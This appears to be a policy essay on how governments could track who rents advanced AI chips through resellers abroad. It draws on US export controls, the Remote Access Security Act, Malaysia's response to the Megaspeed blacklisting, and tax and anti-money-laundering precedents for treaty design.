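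## How states can bind intermediaries abroad

The reseller's bank statements are useful only to an official who can make the reseller hand them over. In the running example, Malaysia has authority over the operator and Singapore over the reseller. The United States has direct authority over neither, but it can decide what the operator may buy next.

### Following the chips abroad

American export law applies to goods as well as companies. It covers products from the United States, foreign products with enough controlled American content, and foreign products made with certain American technology or equipment. The last category falls under the foreign direct product rule, which matters most for AI chips. Nvidia designs the H100 in California, and a Taiwanese company makes it with American software and machines. The chip is therefore subject to US export controls when it reaches Malaysia, even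 if it has never been to the United States. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule keeps the foreign direct product rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips.

The test for American content usually has a minimum, 25% for most destinations. Suppose a Malaysian company puts one American chip worth $30,000 into a machine it sells for $150,000. The American content is 20%, so the machine could normally go to most countries without a US licence. The November rule allows no minimum, probably because assemblers could otherwise avoid the controls by adding enough foreign equipment. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter can't rely on the minimum if anyone in the supply chain has knowledge of a prohibited use.

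The United States has enforced the foreign direct product rule against a company in Singapore. In April 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling more than seven million foreign-made hard drives to Huawei, and the penalty covered both its Californian and Singaporean companies. But Seagate had American assets and wanted to keep trading in the United States. A reseller with four employees in Singapore may have no American assets to seize. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could forbid others to supply the reseller with American goods, but this would have little effect because the reseller doesn't buy any.

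The law is also harder to apply to a company that never holds the chips. BIS requires licences for exports, re-exports and transfers, but a reseller supplies log-ins. American rules prohibit helping somebody else to break them, so a reseller or broker that knowingly arranged an unlicensed Chinese tenancy could be liable. That case is easiest to make if the operator knew too. If the reseller deceived the operator completely, the operator had no "knowledge" and arguably needed no licence, so it's unclear what violation the reseller aided. BIS could argue that the reseller itself made the transfer, but nobody has tested this.

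US officials also need the host government's cooperation to inspect a data centre. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a foreign government prevented an inspection for 60 days, the company would go on a warning list, and after another 60 days it could go on the export blacklist. That December, BIS took about 25 Chinese companies off the warning list because China had allowed the inspections, and blacklisted nine Russian ones. The threat to its companies apparently persuaded China to cooperate. However, an inspector can confirm that 1,000 chips are still in the hall without learning who is logged in to them.

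Control of supply also weakens once an operator has all the chips it wants. An operator that plans to double in size next year has much more to lose by ignoring the US government than one that intends to run its existing servers until they wear out.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could give BIS authority over the rental itself. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Act would add remote access to the activities BIS can control, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers, and let BIS issue licences and impose penalties. Before BIS could control remote access to an item, somebody would have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote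 Access Security Act*. The Act would not set up a register of tenants, and BIS would still have to write the rules.

In the running example, the Act would make the reseller's position clearer. The reseller gives a foreign company access to American-controlled chips over a network, so BIS could require a licence for its contract with the developer, even though someone else owns the chips. If it did, the reseller would break the law directly by renting to the developer without one. A broker that only introduces the two sides provides no access, so BIS would probably still have to show that it had helped with somebody else's violation. Enforcement against the reseller could still be hard, because it is in Singapore and has few or no American assets.

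The Act could make more difference inside the United States. If Amazon buys chips in America and installs them in Virginia, a Chinese company can rent them without any export that would need a licence. BIS could use the Act to control such rentals.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, by the bill's sponsor, Lawler, defines remote access as access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Negligence is a lower standard than the knowledge required by the November rule, and might cover a company that had no warning signs and didn't ask. But the definition is about access by a foreign person, so it is unclear whether the tenant or the supplier has to be negligent.

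The Senate referred the bill to its Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview*. The advocacy group FDD Action was still promoting it and its Senate counterpart in June 2026, in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*. Lawler's amendment was meant to attach the text to a larger bill, probably the annual defence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defence bill by October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act does not appear to have become law by early December. Like the Cloud Security Act, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

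### Blacklisting Megaspeed

In late November 2026 the United States put seven companies on the Entity List, its export blacklist. They included Megaspeed and two Malaysian companies, Speedmatrix and MSFusion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. Sellers now need a US licence to supply these companies with advanced chips.

A landlord of Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, reportedly reacted within days. DayOne, a data-centre company that rented the unit 18 megawatts, began contacting its own lenders on 24 November and told them it would end the relationship within 90 days, according to The Business Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed Malaysian unit following US chip curbs* (2026). Eighteen megawatts would run about 11,000 H100-class chips, on the same rough basis as the estimate for YTL's 96 megawatts.

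All these accounts appear to come from one Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. *DayOne cuts ties with Malaysian Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) credits Bloomberg, and *DayOne cuts ties with MegaSpeed after US chip curbs, Bloomberg News reports* (Coglianese, 2026) includes a note that Reuters could not immediately verify the story. The 90 days have not passed, so even if the report is right, Speedmatrix may still be in the building.

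If Bloomberg's report is right, DayOne went further than the blacklist required, since a listing does not by itself require a landlord to evict a tenant. The sources told Bloomberg that DayOne needed to cut its ties to Megaspeed so that investors would reconsider DayOne's prospects. The landlord needed to borrow money, so the United States got an eviction in Malaysia without having authority over the lease.

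This kind of pressure works on companies that need new servers, bank loans and large leases. It is less effective against a small reseller, whose owner can register a replacement under another name. BIS tried to address part of this problem in September 2025 by extending its blacklist restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one. It then suspended the change until 9 November 2026, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). Even if BIS applies the extension again, it would not cover a new company registered to a relative of the owner.

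Chips still work after a blacklisting. If DayOne evicts Speedmatrix, the servers might move to another landlord. The Straits Times reports that Megaspeed's records list Malaysian agreements with YTL, Bridge Data Centres, GDS and Brightray Science. Moving the chips might need a US licence, but an owner already in trouble with Washington might not apply for one. Officials who know where 11,000 chips are today could then lose track of them.

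BIS also can't blacklist a company it doesn't know about. Megaspeed was a reasonable target by November because so much about it had become public. BIS would probably never have noticed the 1,000-chip reseller in the running example. Operators might also become less willing to report an awkward tenant if they learned that doing so led to a blacklisting and a collapse in their own credit.

### What Malaysia requires

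On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. He couldn't see which law he would use if the company had bought chips for its own data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Twelve days later, after the US had blacklisted Speedmatrix and six other companies, Malaysia was advising data-centre operators not to host the seven companies, lease space to them or provide them with services, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

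That was advice, not a licence condition, and it applied to seven named companies. An operator that followed it would still have no duty to find out who was renting through a reseller.

The law Malaysia is considering would give the government more information. Johari wants companies planning data centres to disclose who will operate them, where they will be and how many GPUs they will bring in. In the example, Malaysia would learn about the operator, the hall and the 1,000 chips, but not about the reseller, the broker or the developer. This would be a useful start, because a government can't check whether operators have reported all their tenants until it knows how many chips they have.

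Malaysia has also controlled the movement of high-performance American AI chips out of the country since July 2025. But a foreign company can rent a chip without the chip leaving Malaysia. Johari said that chips under US restrictions should be for domestic use and not for re-export, and the minister's remark about Speedmatrix suggests that he counted running them in Malaysia as domestic use, even for customers abroad. The US rule treats the same arrangement as supplying computing to China.

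Malaysia has required cloud providers to hold a licence under its communications law since 2022. The licence identifies the provider and demands little else, but the government could use it to require reports on tenants instead of creating a new system. That requirement would be easier to enforce against the operator than against a reseller with no office or machines in Malaysia.

Data-centre and cloud projects brought Malaysia RM123.5 billion of investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), and the new US restrictions threaten projects that depend on Chinese demand. This could push the government either to require tenant reports or to avoid them. The reports might scare off some Chinese customers, but without them Malaysia could have trouble getting chips for everyone else.

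### Singapore, India and Indonesia

The reseller in the running example is in Singapore, as are ByteDance's Spring and Alibaba's Apex. Singapore controls exports of strategic goods and has amended its cybersecurity law so that it can regulate major cloud and data-centre providers. Neither set of rules seems to require a company to report who rents AI chips through it, particularly when the chips are in another country.

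Singapore has used ordinary fraud law instead. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men over servers thought to contain Nvidia chips, accusing them of lying to suppliers about who would use the machines. Prosecutors could presumably bring a similar case against a reseller that deceived an operator to get a contract. This only helps if the operator asked who the tenants would be, so a written declaration is worth having even from a company the operator cannot easily inspect.

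India already makes providers keep much of what a tenancy report would contain. Under directions that its cybersecurity agency issued in April 2022, data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual private networks (VPNs) must record each customer's validated name, address, period of hire, stated purpose and ownership, and keep the information for at least five years. The agency can ask for it, but providers don't send it in routinely. If the example hall were in Mumbai, the operator would have these records on the Singapore reseller, but nothing in the list of required records deals specifically with resale.

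ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN said within about two months that they would remove their physical servers from India, and ExpressVPN continued to serve Indian users from machines in Singapore and Britain. This supports the trade associations' warning that customers and providers will move to avoid identity checks. But VPN companies sell privacy and can quickly replace a few rented servers, while an AI operator that moves has to find megawatts of power elsewhere.

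Indonesia requires foreign online services, including cloud providers, to register if they serve people there. In July 2022 it blocked PayPal, Yahoo and the game shop Steam for missing the deadline. It unblocked PayPal within days, after customers complained that they couldn't reach their money, and the services were back soon after they registered. A large market can evidently make well-known foreign companies register. It would be harder to block a reseller whose only customer connects directly to a data hall in another country.

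### A local representative

The European Union requires some foreign companies to appoint a representative inside the EU. The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, generally requires this of foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law, is more relevant here because it explicitly covers cloud and data-centre providers. A provider that offers services in the EU without being established there must name a representative in a member state where it offers them, and comes under that state's jurisdiction. If it names nobody, any member state where it provides services can take legal action against it.

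For tenancy reports, the representative could keep the reseller's customer files and produce them when asked. Legislators would need to decide whether the representative is liable if those files are false. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, regulators can hold a representative liable for the foreign company's failures. European data-protection authorities interpret the GDPR representative's role more narrowly, mostly as a point of contact. If the law required only that narrower role, a reseller could comply by paying a small firm to forward its correspondence.

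Some companies ignore the requirement. In 2021 the Dutch data-protection authority announced a fine of €525,000 against LocateFamily.com, a foreign website that had no EU representative. Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, has received much larger fines from France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands. When the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024, the authority said that the earlier fines hadn't changed the company's behaviour and that it was looking into making the directors personally liable. A company with no staff or assets in Europe can survive a European fine if its directors are willing to avoid travelling there.

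A condition on selling into a market also has no effect on a reseller that doesn't want customers there. The Singapore reseller sells to one developer in a third country, and has no reason to care whether it can sell to Europeans. Malaysia could instead set a condition on supply, by prohibiting operators from renting more than, say, 76 H100s to any foreign reseller without a representative in Malaysia who holds a current list of tenants. If the representative resigned or refused to produce the list, the operator would have to suspend the account. The reseller would comply because it needed the machines, and Malaysia wouldn't have to collect a fine in Singapore.

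### Three ways to divide the duty

A treaty could save each government from having to enforce its rules in the others' territory. The state hosting the data centres could report all the tenants in them, or each state could be responsible for the intermediaries incorporated under its laws. Alternatively, both the host state and the state of incorporation could file reports, and an international body could match them.

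Under the host-state option, Malaysia would get the number of chips and the dates from the operator, and could inspect the hall if it doubted them. It would have the reseller's name and whatever the reseller had told the operator. If Malaysia made operators collect the names of all later tenants, it would also have the developer's name, but it couldn't order the reseller to show its records.

If duties were based on where a company is incorporated, Singapore would require the reseller to name the developer and could inspect the reseller's contracts and bank records. But Singapore couldn't count the chips, and it might not notice a reseller that filed nothing. The broker's own state would be responsible for the broker. If no party to the treaty had authority over the reseller, this option would produce no information.

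To match reports, the body needs two files about the same capacity. For example, Malaysia reports that the operator rents 1,000 chips to the reseller under contract A. Singapore reports that the reseller rents 1,000 chips to the developer under contract B, and that the capacity comes from contract A. The body can then ask Singapore about any chips in Malaysia's file that are missing from Singapore's.

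The table assumes that each company reports only its own customer.

| What happens in the chain | Host state reports | State of incorporation reports | Both report and the files are matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | The reseller | The developer | The whole chain |
| The reseller files nothing | The reseller | Nothing | The reseller, and 1,000 chips with no declared user |
| The reseller is in a state outside the treaty | The reseller | Nothing | The same gap, with no state obliged to fill it |
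| The developer secretly rents 500 chips to a fourth company | The reseller | The developer | The reseller and developer, with no sign of the fourth company |
| The developer hides its Chinese parent | The reseller | The developer, without its parent | The reseller and developer, without the parent |

Matching is clearly better at catching a company's omissions, but not at catching a lie that appears in both files. The developer's country could help catch such a lie by adding what its company register shows about the parent. If that country is outside the treaty or its register is poor, somebody still has to investigate.

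Megaspeed would have been a good test of these options. If its Malaysian subsidiary did sell through its Singapore one, Malaysia's report would have named only Megaspeed. Singapore would have had Apex's name and could have looked up who owned it, because both companies were in Singapore. Matching the two countries' records would have connected Alibaba's subsidiary to a particular data hall in Malaysia.

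For Nscale and ByteDance, matching would have added much less. Norway's report would already have named Spring, and Britain, where Nscale is based, would have reported the same name. The useful extra information was the identity of Spring's parent, which Singapore's company records might have provided. Under a treaty that required reports only on intermediaries, Singapore would have had nothing to file, because Spring was the tenant.

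### The tax precedent

Governments already exchange reports about foreign account holders under the Common Reporting Standard, in which more than 100 jurisdictions take part. Banks tell their own tax authority about accounts held by residents of other participating countries, and the authority sends the details to those countries. For some companies that do little business, banks must also identify the people in control, so using a shell company does not automatically hide who controls it.

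The United States used the threat of a financial penalty to get foreign banks to report their American customers. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010 (FATCA) required banks to report or lose 30% of certain payments from the United States. Many countries' privacy laws conflicted with this requirement, so more than 100 governments made agreements with Washington that gave banks a lawful way to comply. Under the most common type, banks report to their own government, which passes the information on.

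The United States could try the same with computing by making continued access to chips depend on tenancy reports and letting Malaysia collect them under Malaysian law. This would suit Malaysian operators better than filing directly with BIS. However, tax authorities know roughly what they want from a bank (the customer's identity, balance and income), while governments have yet to agree on whether a Chinese company renting 1,000 chips in Malaysia is a problem.

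The United States never joined the Common Reporting Standard, and under its FATCA agreements it gives foreign governments less information than it receives. Malaysia might reasonably ask whether an AI treaty would tell it which Malaysian companies were renting chips in Virginia.

### What draft AI treaties say

The published proposals focus much more on chips and training runs than on rental chains. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, which the institute advocates. Its rules for declared and monitored sites would apply to clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100s, or about 250,000 TPP, a fiftieth of the threshold in the November rule. The draft would also ban training runs above 10^24 operations, which the running example's 1,000 chips could reach in about a month.

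The duties in that draft fall on states, for chips within their territory or control. In the example chain, Malaysia would have to declare the hall and let monitors check its use, whether the operator rented the chips to one company or fifty. Resale would then be much less of an obstacle, because if monitors can establish that nobody is doing a forbidden training run, they don't need to know who is renting the chips. They would need names if they found a forbidden run and wanted to know who else was involved, or if a developer stayed under the limit at each of several sites.

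*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) proposes that an international organisation certify whole jurisdictions instead of inspecting every company. States would refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and would not export AI chips to those jurisdictions. Trager and colleagues modelled this partly on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the anti-money-laundering body. A state could lose its certificate for failing to supervise its cloud companies, so the proposal could accommodate a duty on resellers. It doesn't specify which state would be responsible for a reseller in Singapore that sells computing from Malaysia.

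*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* comes closer to a tenancy report because it includes logs and identity checks, but these start with the provider's customer. None of the three seems to have a rule for matching an operator's files in one country with a reseller's in another. Drafters would have to add one or accept relying mostly on monitors at the site.

### How the FATF puts pressure on governments

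More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the FATF's standards, although it has no power to fine a bank or change a country's law. Assessors from other countries review each jurisdiction and publish the results. They rate separately whether the country has the necessary laws and whether those laws work. A country with serious failings can go on the "grey list", with an agreed plan for getting off it. The worst cases go on the "black list", and the FATF asks other countries to take measures against them.

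Countries have generally tried hard to get off these lists. The FATF named 23 jurisdictions as uncooperative in 2000 and 2001 and had removed all of them by October 2006. Pakistan went on the grey list in 2018 and worked through 34 required actions before it came off in 2022. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than comparable unlisted countries. She attributed much of the pressure to banks and investors, which treat a listing as a sign of risk.

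That pressure can be expensive. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Listed countries often have other troubles, so the effect of the listing itself is hard to isolate, but even a much smaller effect would concern a finance minister. DayOne's reported worries about its lenders suggest that a list of countries with poorly supervised data centres could have a similar effect.

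The FATF has been better at getting laws passed than at making them work. In 2022 it reported that 76% of the countries reviewed had satisfactory laws overall, up from 36% in 2012. About half had adequate laws for identifying the true owners of companies, but fewer than one in ten were getting good results. That is discouraging for tenancy reports, since a hidden parent company is the hardest thing for them to reveal. A new treaty body would rely on many of the same company registers.

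Reviewers are also more patient with powerful countries. In 2016 FATF assessors gave the United States their lowest rating for its rules on identifying who owns companies, but FATF didn't put it on the grey list. They raised the rating in 2024 after Congress created the register of owners from which American companies are now exempt. A computing treaty would have the same problem if its reviewers could put Malaysia on a grey list but not the United States or China.

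The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is already threatening something similar on its own. In its November rule, it warns that countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status under US export controls and blacklisting of the companies involved. The Commerce Secretary can also add countries to the five that now need licences because of the risk of diversion. These penalties could come much faster than an FATF listing, which usually follows a long review. But a government that wants to avoid them would have to satisfy US officials, without the say that FATF members have in setting standards and judging other countries.

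### Sovereignty

Malaysia has said for years that it recognises only sanctions imposed by the United Nations Security Council. Its advice about the seven blacklisted companies is hard to reconcile with that position, and shows how much it will compromise when its supply of chips is at risk. Compliance of this kind may not last, and a government that supervises its operators only to please the United States has little reason to look for tenants that US officials don't know about.

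A treaty would answer part of the objection, because Malaysia would have agreed to the duty and could write its own law for it. The treaty could also let Malaysia keep most of the information at home. To match files, an international body needs contract references, company codes, numbers of chips and dates. It could hold these in coded form and ask for a company's name only when two files don't match or a total passes a threshold. That would protect the French AI company in Malaysia from most foreign officials, but not from Malaysian ones.

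China's participation is the hardest part. Without China, the parties would have trouble checking whether the developer's parent was Chinese. With China as a member, both the Chinese and US governments could learn from matched reports which Chinese companies were renting abroad. Some tenants would dislike disclosure to Beijing as much as disclosure to Washington. A 2021 Chinese law also lets Chinese companies sue those who carry out foreign measures that discriminate against them. An operator in Malaysia could therefore lose its chip supply if it kept a Chinese tenant, or be sued in China if it evicted that tenant. Reporting all large tenants, regardless of nationality, would be easier to defend than refusing to serve one group.

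### Moving to countries or chips outside the rules

If a treaty covered Malaysia and Singapore but not a neighbouring country, the developer could rent in that country when its contract ended. Tenants can leave much faster than anyone can build a data centre, so at first they would compete for the neighbour's empty capacity, which would limit how much computing could move. If chip-exporting countries also refused to supply states outside the treaty, capacity there would grow slowly.

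The reseller could move much more easily than the machines. It could close its Singapore company, open one in a country outside the treaty, and keep renting from the same operator in Malaysia. Duties based on where it is incorporated would immediately stop applying. The host state can prevent this by allowing operators to sell large blocks only to resellers in participating states, or to those with a local representative who has the tenant files. Honest resellers elsewhere would lose business or have to open an office, which seems tolerable if the rule applies only above $1.8 million a year.

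Chips from outside the American supply chain are a bigger long-term problem for US controls, because a threat to withhold Nvidia chips has no effect on a data centre full of Huawei's. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using Huawei chips, but the government distanced itself from the announcement within about a day. Malaysia was evidently interested in the chips, but not enough to risk a quarrel with Washington. That could change as Chinese chips improve, or if American licences become too hard to get.

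A treaty could count all chips by performance, regardless of manufacturer. An operator with Huawei chips equivalent to 1,000 H100s would then have to report its tenants under the same rules as one with 1,000 H100s. But China would have to agree to disclose its suppliers' sales, or the other parties would have to find the data centers through power connections and inspections. The United States can impose its current controls without China's agreement, but they cover only chips with an American connection.
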